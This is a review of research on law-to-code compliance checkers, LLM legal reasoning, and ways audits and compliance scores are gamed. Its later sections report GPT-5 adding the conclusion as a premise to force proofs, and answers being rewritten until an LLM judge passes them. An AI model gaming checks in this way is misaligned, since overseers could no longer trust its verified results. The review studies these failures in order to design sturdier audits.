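In an "if, then" constraint, a company that obeyed a rule looks the same as one the rule never covered. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, keep the two apart by translating each provision into three pieces of code:

- an applicability condition, which determines whether the provision covers the case
- a compliance condition, which determines whether the party did what the provision requires
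- an effect, which changes how other provisions apply, for example by lifting a requirement to get consent

If the first condition fails, the program skips the provision. Otherwise it applies the effect, runs any sub-provisions and then tests compliance. A violation therefore always means that the provision applied and was not complied with.

The main example is Article 26(2) of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which requires an organization that outsources the processing of personal data to publish the details so that people can look them up at any time. One agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. When a language model judged the case directly, it accepted the late publication as compliance.

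Code-as-Auditor splits each condition into questions about who, what, when and where, using a scheme from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. The "when" question is whether the agency had disclosed the outsourcing in June 2020. The agency had not, so the program reports a violation.

GPT-5 wrote, checked and revised the code for each law. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered the questions about each case. The Korean test used 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator, and the European tests used an existing benchmark. The table gives F1 scores for finding the violated articles.

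| Law | Small model alone | Best earlier formal method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Korean privacy act | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

The improvement is largest for the Korean act, which has the most cross-references per article. There the system found 80 percent of the violations. That figure and the F1 score together imply that about 42 percent of the violations it reported were real, compared with about 18 percent for the small model alone. This is accurate enough for deciding which files a lawyer should read first, but not for accusing anyone of a violation.

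A missing answer counts against finding a violation, in line with the regulator's burden of proof. But the program cannot distinguish a file that lacks the evidence from one in which the model overlooked it, so the model's oversights favour the company. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that GPT-5's self-check establishes only that the code is well formed, not that it preserves the statute's meaning.

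They tried the method on two American tasks from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models. On a telemarketing rule, it scored 92.0 percent, against 90.7 for GPT-5 alone. On tax law, it scored 82.7 percent, against 81.3 for GPT-5 Mini, the best model working directly. The lead on tax law is smaller than the variation between runs, and other results on the same material cast more doubt on it.

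### Correct rules, misread facts

The tax task comes from SARA, a dataset introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). It contains nine simplified sections of the US tax code, 276 yes-or-no questions and 100 questions about how much tax someone owes. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues gave the yes-or-no questions directly to language models. GPT-5 scored 92.7 percent, compared with the 78.8 percent Kim and colleagues had measured, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.0 percent, compared with 63.8. Differences in the prompts or the choice of questions may explain this, but both gaps are much larger than the lead of 1.4 points.

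SARA is more useful for finding the source of errors, because people have translated all its rules and cases into Prolog by hand. Researchers can replace a model's rules with correct ones and count the errors that remain. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) did this for the 100 tax amounts. "No answer" means the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds.

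| Method | GPT-4.1: right / wrong / no answer | o3: right / wrong / no answer | GPT-5: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax itself | 48 / 52 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Model writes the rules and the facts | 39 / 31 / 30 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| Hand-written rules, model writes the facts | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

With hand-written rules, GPT-4.1's wrong answers fell from 31 to 8, which suggests that most of its errors had been in the rules it wrote. But in the last row the models also saw five similar cases with correct translations, which would have helped them write the facts, so the hand-written rules may not account for the whole drop. For o3 the change made little difference, so a stronger model may already get most of the rules right.

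The 8 to 13 wrong answers in the last row must come from the translation of the case, since they can't come from the rules or from the arithmetic, which Prolog does exactly. Kordjamshidi and colleagues found the same weakness on yes-or-no questions that need no arithmetic. GPT-5 got 90 percent of these right by answering directly, but only 81 percent when it translated the facts for hand-written rules. Putting a story into a fixed vocabulary can evidently lose something the model understands when it reads the text.

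Using Prolog can work better than answering directly when a question involves arithmetic, especially with unfamiliar figures. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, GPT-5's direct score fell from 98 to 73 percent, while its score with Prolog stayed at 95 percent. Part of the fall may be due to memorization, since several models could pick SARA's original wording out of a set of paraphrases far more often than chance. The new questions may also be harder, because many of the false amounts differ from the true ones by only 1 to 5 percent. In either case, the result matters for tax because the thresholds change every year.

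Different kinds of error rarely produce the same wrong number, so comparing answers from two methods is a simple safeguard. Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer only if GPT-4.1's own calculation agreed with the result from the hand-written rules. They accepted 47 answers, all of them correct, and left 53 cases for a human.

### Three repairs to a contract checker

In practice nobody has a perfect set of rules to swap in, so a reviewer has to trace each error by hand. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes how this works for confidentiality agreements. The system turns a company's negotiating guidelines into rules built from small factual questions. One rule flags agreements that treat spoken information as confidential without requiring written confirmation. A language model answers two questions, whether the definition covers spoken information and whether the agreement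 requires a written summary, and quotes its evidence. A solver then applies the rule.

The company's legal team supplied or verified the correct answers for 95 guidelines and five real agreements, 475 decisions in all.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 for violations | Right in all ten repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "compliant" | 86.5% | none | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 reads the guideline and the agreement | 75.8% | 42.2 | 69.1% |
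| PolicyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 93.4% | 73.7 | 92.1% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never finds anything scores 86.5 percent. PolicyGuard does have an advantage in F1 score, although newer models reduce it. On a subset of 40 guidelines and four agreements, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 working from the raw guidelines, while PolicyGuard scored 70.8 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

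False alarms remain common. Between 48 and 84 percent of PolicyGuard's flags were correct, depending on the agreement. One possible reason is that the researchers tested each rule on a passage that breaks it and repaired the rule if it failed to flag the passage. A rule that flags too much would pass that test. Testing each rule on a compliant passage as well would help catch this problem.

Malik and colleagues report three repairs, each to a different part of the system. In one rule, a question about whether information had to be marked confidential included the words "at the time of disclosure", which added a time limit the guideline wasn't meant to have. They reworded the question and left the rule unchanged. In another, the model had answered every question correctly but the rule combined the answers too broadly, so they changed the formula and tested it on several kinds of clause. In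 the third, the facts and the rule were both right, but the lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that agreement. They recorded an exception instead of narrowing the rule, because a narrower rule could have missed a real problem in a later contract.

### When the answer depends on case law

The third repair needed a lawyer's judgment, and applying some statutes requires it in every case. Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act lets the trustee of a bankrupt estate undo transactions that harmed creditors. Suppose a director buys the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and pays by cancelling a loan he claims to have made to the company. To undo the sale, the trustee must show that it was voluntary, that it harmed the creditors, and that both sides knew or should have known it would. For certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge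 unless someone rebuts the presumption.

Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, wrote this structure by hand in Catala, the language with built-in exceptions, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. The open-textured terms are yes-or-no inputs. For each one, a language model reads the facts and similar rulings from a collection of 846 Dutch judgments, then gives an answer with reasons. Catala then combines the answers with the dates.

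They tested three models on ten cases, most of them from a law journal that publishes notable rulings. The table gives F1 scores for each term when the search retrieved five judgments.

| Term | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Harm to creditors | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Knowledge | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Correct final verdicts | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

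Ten cases are too few to rank the models. If a system gets seven right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. The cases are also harder than average, because managers settle routine ones out of court. The weakness on knowledge is still clear, since only 14 percent of GPT-5.5's positive findings were right, although it found 60 percent of the points the annotator had marked as true.

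Some of this cannot be determined from the facts alone. In one case, all three models found the debtor's knowledge unproven, but the court had treated it as established because the other side had not disputed it firmly enough.

Retrieving precedents did not clearly help. The three models got seven, seven and six verdicts right both with five judgments and with none. The judgments gave the models something to cite, and in one case GPT-5.5 cited a ruling that the court itself had relied on. But in the same case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited another precedent for opposite conclusions. A bank had made a mistake, and the debtor had passed the money on to a third party. Gemini followed the precedent and found harm to the creditors. GPT-5.5 distinguished it because the payment only corrected the mistake, and the court agreed. A real and relevant citation therefore does not show that the conclusion is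 correct, though it gives the losing side something specific to challenge.

The hand-written rules prevented at least one error. Mistral applied the presumption of knowledge to a transaction in 2005, placing it within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009. Catala compared the dates and rejected the presumption, but the model's written explanation still relied on it, so anyone who read only the explanation would have seen a reason that did not affect the verdict. Boven and colleagues suggest changing the prompts to fix this. It would be safer to generate the explanation from the inputs and rules that Catala actually used, and to quote the model only on the terms it decided.

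## Whether compliance scores can be gamed

Suppose a lender made 1,000 decisions last month. Forty applicants were over the debt limit without a guarantor, and the lender broke the rule by approving 20 of them. Its compliance score is 98 percent if the auditor counts all 1,000 decisions, but 50 percent if the auditor counts only the 40 to which the rule applied.

The higher figure depends on vacuous satisfaction, which means counting a conditional rule as obeyed when its condition never arose. The other 960 files are no evidence that the lender follows the rule, because the lender could not have broken it in those cases.

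### One record, many scores

The choice of rules can raise the score further. If the auditor adds nine rules that applied to no decisions that month, each of the nine scores 100 percent over all decisions, and the average for the ten rules is 99.8 percent.

Weights matter even when the auditor leaves out the vacuous cases. Suppose a second rule requires the lender to notify every applicant within 30 days, and it did so 990 times out of 1,000. The lender then scores 50 percent on the debt rule and 99 percent on the notice rule, which combine in different ways:

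| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the two rules, equal weights | 74.5% |
| Average, with nine times the weight on notices | 94.1% |
| All 1,040 applicable checks pooled | 97.1% |

Pooling gives the notice rule 25 times the weight of the debt rule because the notice rule came up 25 times as often.

The choice of test cases can also change the score. Suppose the lender's model refused all 20 applicants with debts above 45 percent of income and approved all 20 with debts between 40 and 45 percent. It would get a perfect score if the test set contained only the first group and zero if it contained only the second. A random sample of 100 decisions would contain two violations on average, but about 12 percent of such samples would contain none.

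A score that counts only applicable cases can also be gamed by recording violations as cases the rule doesn't cover. If staff record 10 of the 20 unlawful loans as under the limit, those loans are no longer counted and the score rises from 50 to 67 percent. An auditor should therefore choose the rules, weights and test cases before seeing any results, report counts for each rule, such as "20 violations in 40 cases", and check some of the files recorded as outside the rule.

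### Rewriting answers until they pass

A company can also change its outputs until a checker accepts them. Bayless and colleagues tried this with the 522 questions and answers from the main test of Amazon's policy checker. Whenever a checker rejected an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote it using the checker's comments, for up to ten rounds. When the checker was a single language model, the pass rate rose from 42.0 percent to 94.6 percent after one round and 99.8 percent after ten.

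The researchers then gave the final answers to three other checkers. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the soundness and recall values reported in the paper.

| Checker | Original answers passed | Answers passed after rewriting for the single judge |
|---|---|---|
| The single judge | 42.0% | 99.8% |
| A judge with different instructions | 38.7% | about 81% |
| Three judges, all agreeing | 23.8% | about 56% |
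| Amazon's solver, three translations agreeing | 10.5% | about 10% |

The solver rejected about nine in ten of the final answers, and its pass rate hardly changed. Some of the rejected answers may have been correct, because the solver also rejected most correct answers in the main test. The other language model judges passed about twice as many answers as before. The rewriting may have corrected some answers, or it may have produced text that language models tend to approve, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

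There is a little more evidence from the 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. After rewriting, the single judge passed an answer to all 14, while the solver passed only one when it supplied the comments itself. The paper counts every pass as an error, although a rewritten answer saying that the document doesn't settle the question would be correct.

Answers can also be rewritten to satisfy the solver. In a separate test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of solver feedback raised the share of valid answers from 10.8 to 43.9 percent. Most of the gain came from answers that had lacked a condition. For example, "You qualify for parental leave" might become "You qualify if you have a year's service and have sent the form." The added conditions make the answer more accurate, but a chatbot could also write "You qualify if you meet all the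 conditions," which is valid under almost any policy and gives the employee no useful information. An auditor should check both that an answer is valid and that it uses the facts the user gave.

### When a model writes its own premises

In Amazon's experiment, the model could change the answer but not the formal rules. A model that also writes the rules could prove any conclusion by adding it as an assumption. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 303 logic puzzles, each with a few English premises and a conclusion. The models had to translate each puzzle into the proof language Lean, then prove the conclusion, disprove it or report that they could do neither. The paper defines gaming by its result, as a translation error that allows a proof that a faithful translation would not.

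One study found no systematic gaming when the same model did both the translation and the proof. The researchers also told the models which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false" for each puzzle, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. When told to prove the wrong answer, the models usually reported failure rather than force a proof.

A language model judge rated the translations as faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong proofs that the researchers analysed from these runs. The share with unfaithful translations was 35 percent with the hint and 16 percent without it. This difference may matter, but it is based on only 29 unfaithful cases.

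The researchers then separated the two steps, so that the model first translated the puzzle and a second prompt told it to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. On the larger set of puzzles, GPT-5's wrong "true" or "false" answers rose from 21 to 111 over three runs. In 107 of the 909 two-stage runs on both sets, GPT-5 added premises of its own. The researchers analysed 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new premise was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after failed attempts at a proof. The design may have encouraged it, because the model couldn't correct a poor translation.

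DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation afterwards, but its original translation was sometimes wrong. In one puzzle, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Nothing in the premises links Tokyo to those games. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it mentioned the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and then added the conclusion as a premise, but still answered "uncertain".

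Comparing the two stages exposes GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which the language model judge also missed. An auditor can prevent such additions by keeping the rules in a file that the model can't edit. To catch a mistranslation, someone has to compare the translation with the original text. The tests used short puzzles rather than statutes, and the models hadn't been trained to pass this check, so the results don't show what such training would do.

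### A legal checker as a training reward

Heydari and Leowald propose that kind of training for models that translate law into their extended version of Catala. A translation would earn full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples, partial credit if it is well formed but fails the tests, and nothing if it is malformed. They argue that a capable model can learn to exploit rewards from human raters and language model judges, whereas a deterministic checker rewards only what it can certify. They call their reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense".

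This claim holds only for what the checker certifies. A translation of the lending rule that omitted the guarantor exception would get a full score if no test included a guarantor, and training would then reinforce the mistake. According to the same article, nobody has benchmarked the system yet.

The proposal includes a faithfulness check that translates the code back into English and compares it with the statute. This check affects only the size of the reward, and it brings back some of the uncertain judgment that the checker was meant to replace. Legal experts would review cases where some attempts pass and others fail, or where uncertainty is high. If every attempt drops the same exception and passes, the system discards the whole group, so an expert would probably never see it. Keeping some tests out of the reward and having lawyers read a sample of the translations that always pass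 would make such errors easier to find.

### What an auditor can detect

A company has more ways than a model to influence an audit, since it may be able to show auditors different behaviour from what customers experience or give them selected data. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) cites discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies at Meta. Technical faults can also cause such discrepancies, so a discrepancy justifies investigation but doesn't prove deceit.

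If a company's answers look like those of a fair system, an auditor who sees only the official interface provably can't detect manipulation, however many queries they send. The remedy is a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the interface that ordinary users see.

The two sources don't have to match perfectly. Suppose the official interface records each applicant's gender but the public form has only a name. In the study, a method that guesses gender from first names was right 94.2 percent of the time, so an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor raises an alarm only if there are more mismatches than wrong guesses can explain.

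The researchers simulated a model that gave women favourable results at 24 percent of the men's rate. To appear to pass the four-fifths test, the company had to falsify about 32 percent of the unfavourable answers about women. An auditor who used 127 of a budget of 750 queries for comparisons had a 70 percent chance of detecting this. The paper's formula implies about 43 mismatches at that rate and almost certain detection, so the 70 percent figure may be too low. Using about 340 queries for comparisons raised the reported chance of detection to 100 percent, but left fewer queries for estimating the gap between women and men.

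The company must not supply the expected error rate, because it could make the extra mismatches look normal by persuading the auditor that names are a poor guide to gender. The auditor should get the rate from a census or another outside source. For a lender, the second source could be decision letters that applicants agree to share.

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly what the answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who holds cases with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the company's answers differ from them too often. The paper proves that this check fails if the company knows the auditor's reference data, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Public benchmark datasets are therefore a poor basis for catching a dishonest company.

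Private data make compliance scores harder to game but don't always prevent it. In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census records, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the audit grew from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero for detecting smiles, but not in the other three settings plotted. Unmanipulated models are nearly always right about smiles, so falsified answers stand out. Loan defaults are much harder to predict, which probably gives a dishonest lender more room to falsify answers.

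### How much a single audit leaves open

A company can also pass an honest audit and change its model afterwards. Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far it could then widen the gap in approval rates without changing any decision the auditor had seen. Even if the auditor chooses the best possible cases, the company can increase the gap by at least:

(N − B) / size of the larger group

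B is the number of cases in the audit. N is the number of people the company refused in the favoured group plus the number it approved in the other. The company could widen the gap by reversing these decisions.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 550 of 1,000 women, a gap of five percentage points. It could widen the gap by reversing its decisions on the 400 men it refused and the 550 women it approved, so N is 950. After an audit of 100 cases, the lender could still widen the gap by (950 − 100)/1,000, or 85 points, and after an audit of 500 cases, by 45 points.

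The auditor in this calculation concentrates on decisions the lender might reverse, which gives a distorted picture of the current model. If the audit must instead cover 50 men and 50 women and estimate the true gap to within five points, the auditor can use fewer of the 100 cases to protect decisions from reversal. The possible increase then rises to 89.5 points.

These figures assume that the company can freely change any decision outside the audit. In the researchers' experiments with ordinary classifiers, the possible manipulation was smaller and fell as the audit grew, but it never disappeared. A real lender would also lose money by approving every man who applied. The formula covers only a single audit. A second random sample after the change would easily reveal a gap of 90 points, so repeated audits at unpredictable times seem a better use of a limited budget than one large audit on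 an announced date.

### Auditing a lender through a simple description

Regulators may be unable to examine a complex model in full, even when the lender cooperates. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers a regulator who sees only a simplified description of a credit model, a linear formula with a few variables. The lender may use any model whose description meets the regulator's conditions, so it can still pursue its own interests through the parts of the model that the description leaves out.

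A 2023 version of the paper tested this on US credit bureau data. The lender's model used more than 500 variables and was trained on data from over 200,000 borrowers. The regulator wanted similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants. One kind of description used the variables that best summarized the model's overall behaviour, while a targeted description used those most closely related to differences between the groups.

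| Regulation | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 percentage points |
| Complex model, general description | 0.9 |
| Complex model, targeted description | close to zero |
| Simple, fully transparent model | 3.5 |

The simple model was also much worse at predicting who would repay. Being able to read a whole model is therefore less useful than it sounds if the model itself treats the groups differently. The theory does, however, favour simple models when the interests of lender and regulator differ widely, or when simple models are almost as accurate as complex ones.

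The result depends on an accurate description of the model the lender actually uses, so it doesn't protect against a lender that shows the regulator a different model. A description aimed at group differences could also miss other problems, so an auditor with several concerns will need several descriptions. The researchers used different variables for a second regulator, who was concerned about losses in a recession.

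In an earlier draft, Blattner and colleagues argue that ignoring the model and penalizing lenders for bad results is generally not the best policy, because results also depend on events outside the lender's control. A lender that fails its audit whenever defaults are high may refuse all risky applicants in case a recession comes. It would then do well on the measure while turning away people who would have repaid.

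### When a score limits the harm

Some scores can guarantee a limit on harm even if the platform tries to manipulate them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, prove this for systems that recommend online content to children. A classifier gives each item a harm score between 0 and 1, and the audit averages the scores of the items the platform recommends. This average can be gamed because the same harmful material can get a high score in one form and a low score in another. In a small invented example, a platform could meet a limit of 0.10 on the average score while recommending only harmful material.

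Their solution is to group items that mean the same thing and give every item in a group the group's highest score. Changing the wording or the thumbnail within a group then makes no difference. The audit can also state a ceiling:

share of harmful recommendations ≤ average score / coverage + labelling error

The auditor finds the coverage by taking the highest score in each harmful group and then picking the lowest of these. If the limit on the average score is 0.20, the coverage is 0.85 and there are no labelling errors, at most 0.20/0.85 = 0.235, or 23.5 percent, of recommendations can be harmful. In the example, the platform's most profitable choice under this limit made 7.4 percent of them harmful. Scoring each item separately gives a coverage of only 0.10, because one harmful item has that score. The ceiling is then 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200 percent, which doesn't limit the harmful share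 at all.

A platform could exploit labelling errors even when average accuracy is high. If 2 percent of the items labelled harmless are harmful, the platform could recommend only those items. The auditor therefore needs a limit on the error for every item, or has to check each one.

A similar calculation puts a ceiling on the violation rate in rule-based audits. Suppose a checker flags 2 percent of a chatbot's answers and catches at least half of every kind of violation. Then at most 2/0.5 = 4 percent of the answers break the policy. If it catches 90 percent of wrong answers about refunds but only 10 percent of those about parental leave, the ceiling is 2/0.1 = 20 percent. The lowest detection rate sets the ceiling because all the violations might be of the kind the checker catches least often. If the checker misses one kind entirely, there is no useful ceiling.

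Legal audits can use the same grouping. If a checker passes one wording of an answer and rejects another with the same meaning, the auditor should count both as failures. But deciding that two answers mean the same in law takes legal judgment, which makes them harder to match than two captions on one video. The proof also assumes that the groups are fixed in advance and ignores sampling error, and the researchers tested the result only on synthetic data. Even where the proof holds, an upper limit on the overall rate does little to help a particular customer who was wrongly refused.

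### Tying the audit to the deployed model

Cryptography can make it harder to swap models. Scaramuzza and colleagues apply their zero-knowledge proofs, which don't reveal the model, to an audit of a bank's credit-risk model. The bank first gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, which any change to the model would alter. Each proof then shows that the model with this fingerprint computed a particular score from approved data.

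Producing a proof for a credit model with about 7,800 parameters took 0.7 seconds, around 100,000 times as long as running the model. It took 0.4 or 0.6 seconds, depending on the software, for a 110-parameter model that predicts income, and about eight seconds for an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters. Checking a proof for either of the two small models took a third of a second or less. These delays are acceptable for an occasional audit, and even for a lender with a small model and a few thousand applications a day.

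The proof applies to a slightly rounded version of the model, and the rounding can change results by up to about 0.1 percent. A score of 0.4998 could therefore become 0.5002, which matters if the lender approves everyone above 0.50. The auditor should check how many decisions fall that close to the threshold.

A larger problem is that the proof identifies the model in the audit, not the one that serves customers. A dishonest bank could produce valid proofs with the approved model while using another to decide real customers' applications. In the researchers' example, the approved data are a test set that the regulator has validated, so the proofs don't cover customers. The researchers suggest closing this gap with secure hardware that reports which model is running, signed records of each model the bank loads, or a tamper-evident log of every input and output.

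A lender could also attach a proof to every decision letter. At 0.7 seconds each, 1,000 letters would take about 12 minutes of computing. Verma and colleagues assume in their calculation that the lender can change its model after the audit without anyone noticing, which would no longer be possible if applicants or their advisers checked the proofs. Applicants would also need to see the facts the model used, because a file with the wrong debt figure would still produce a valid proof.
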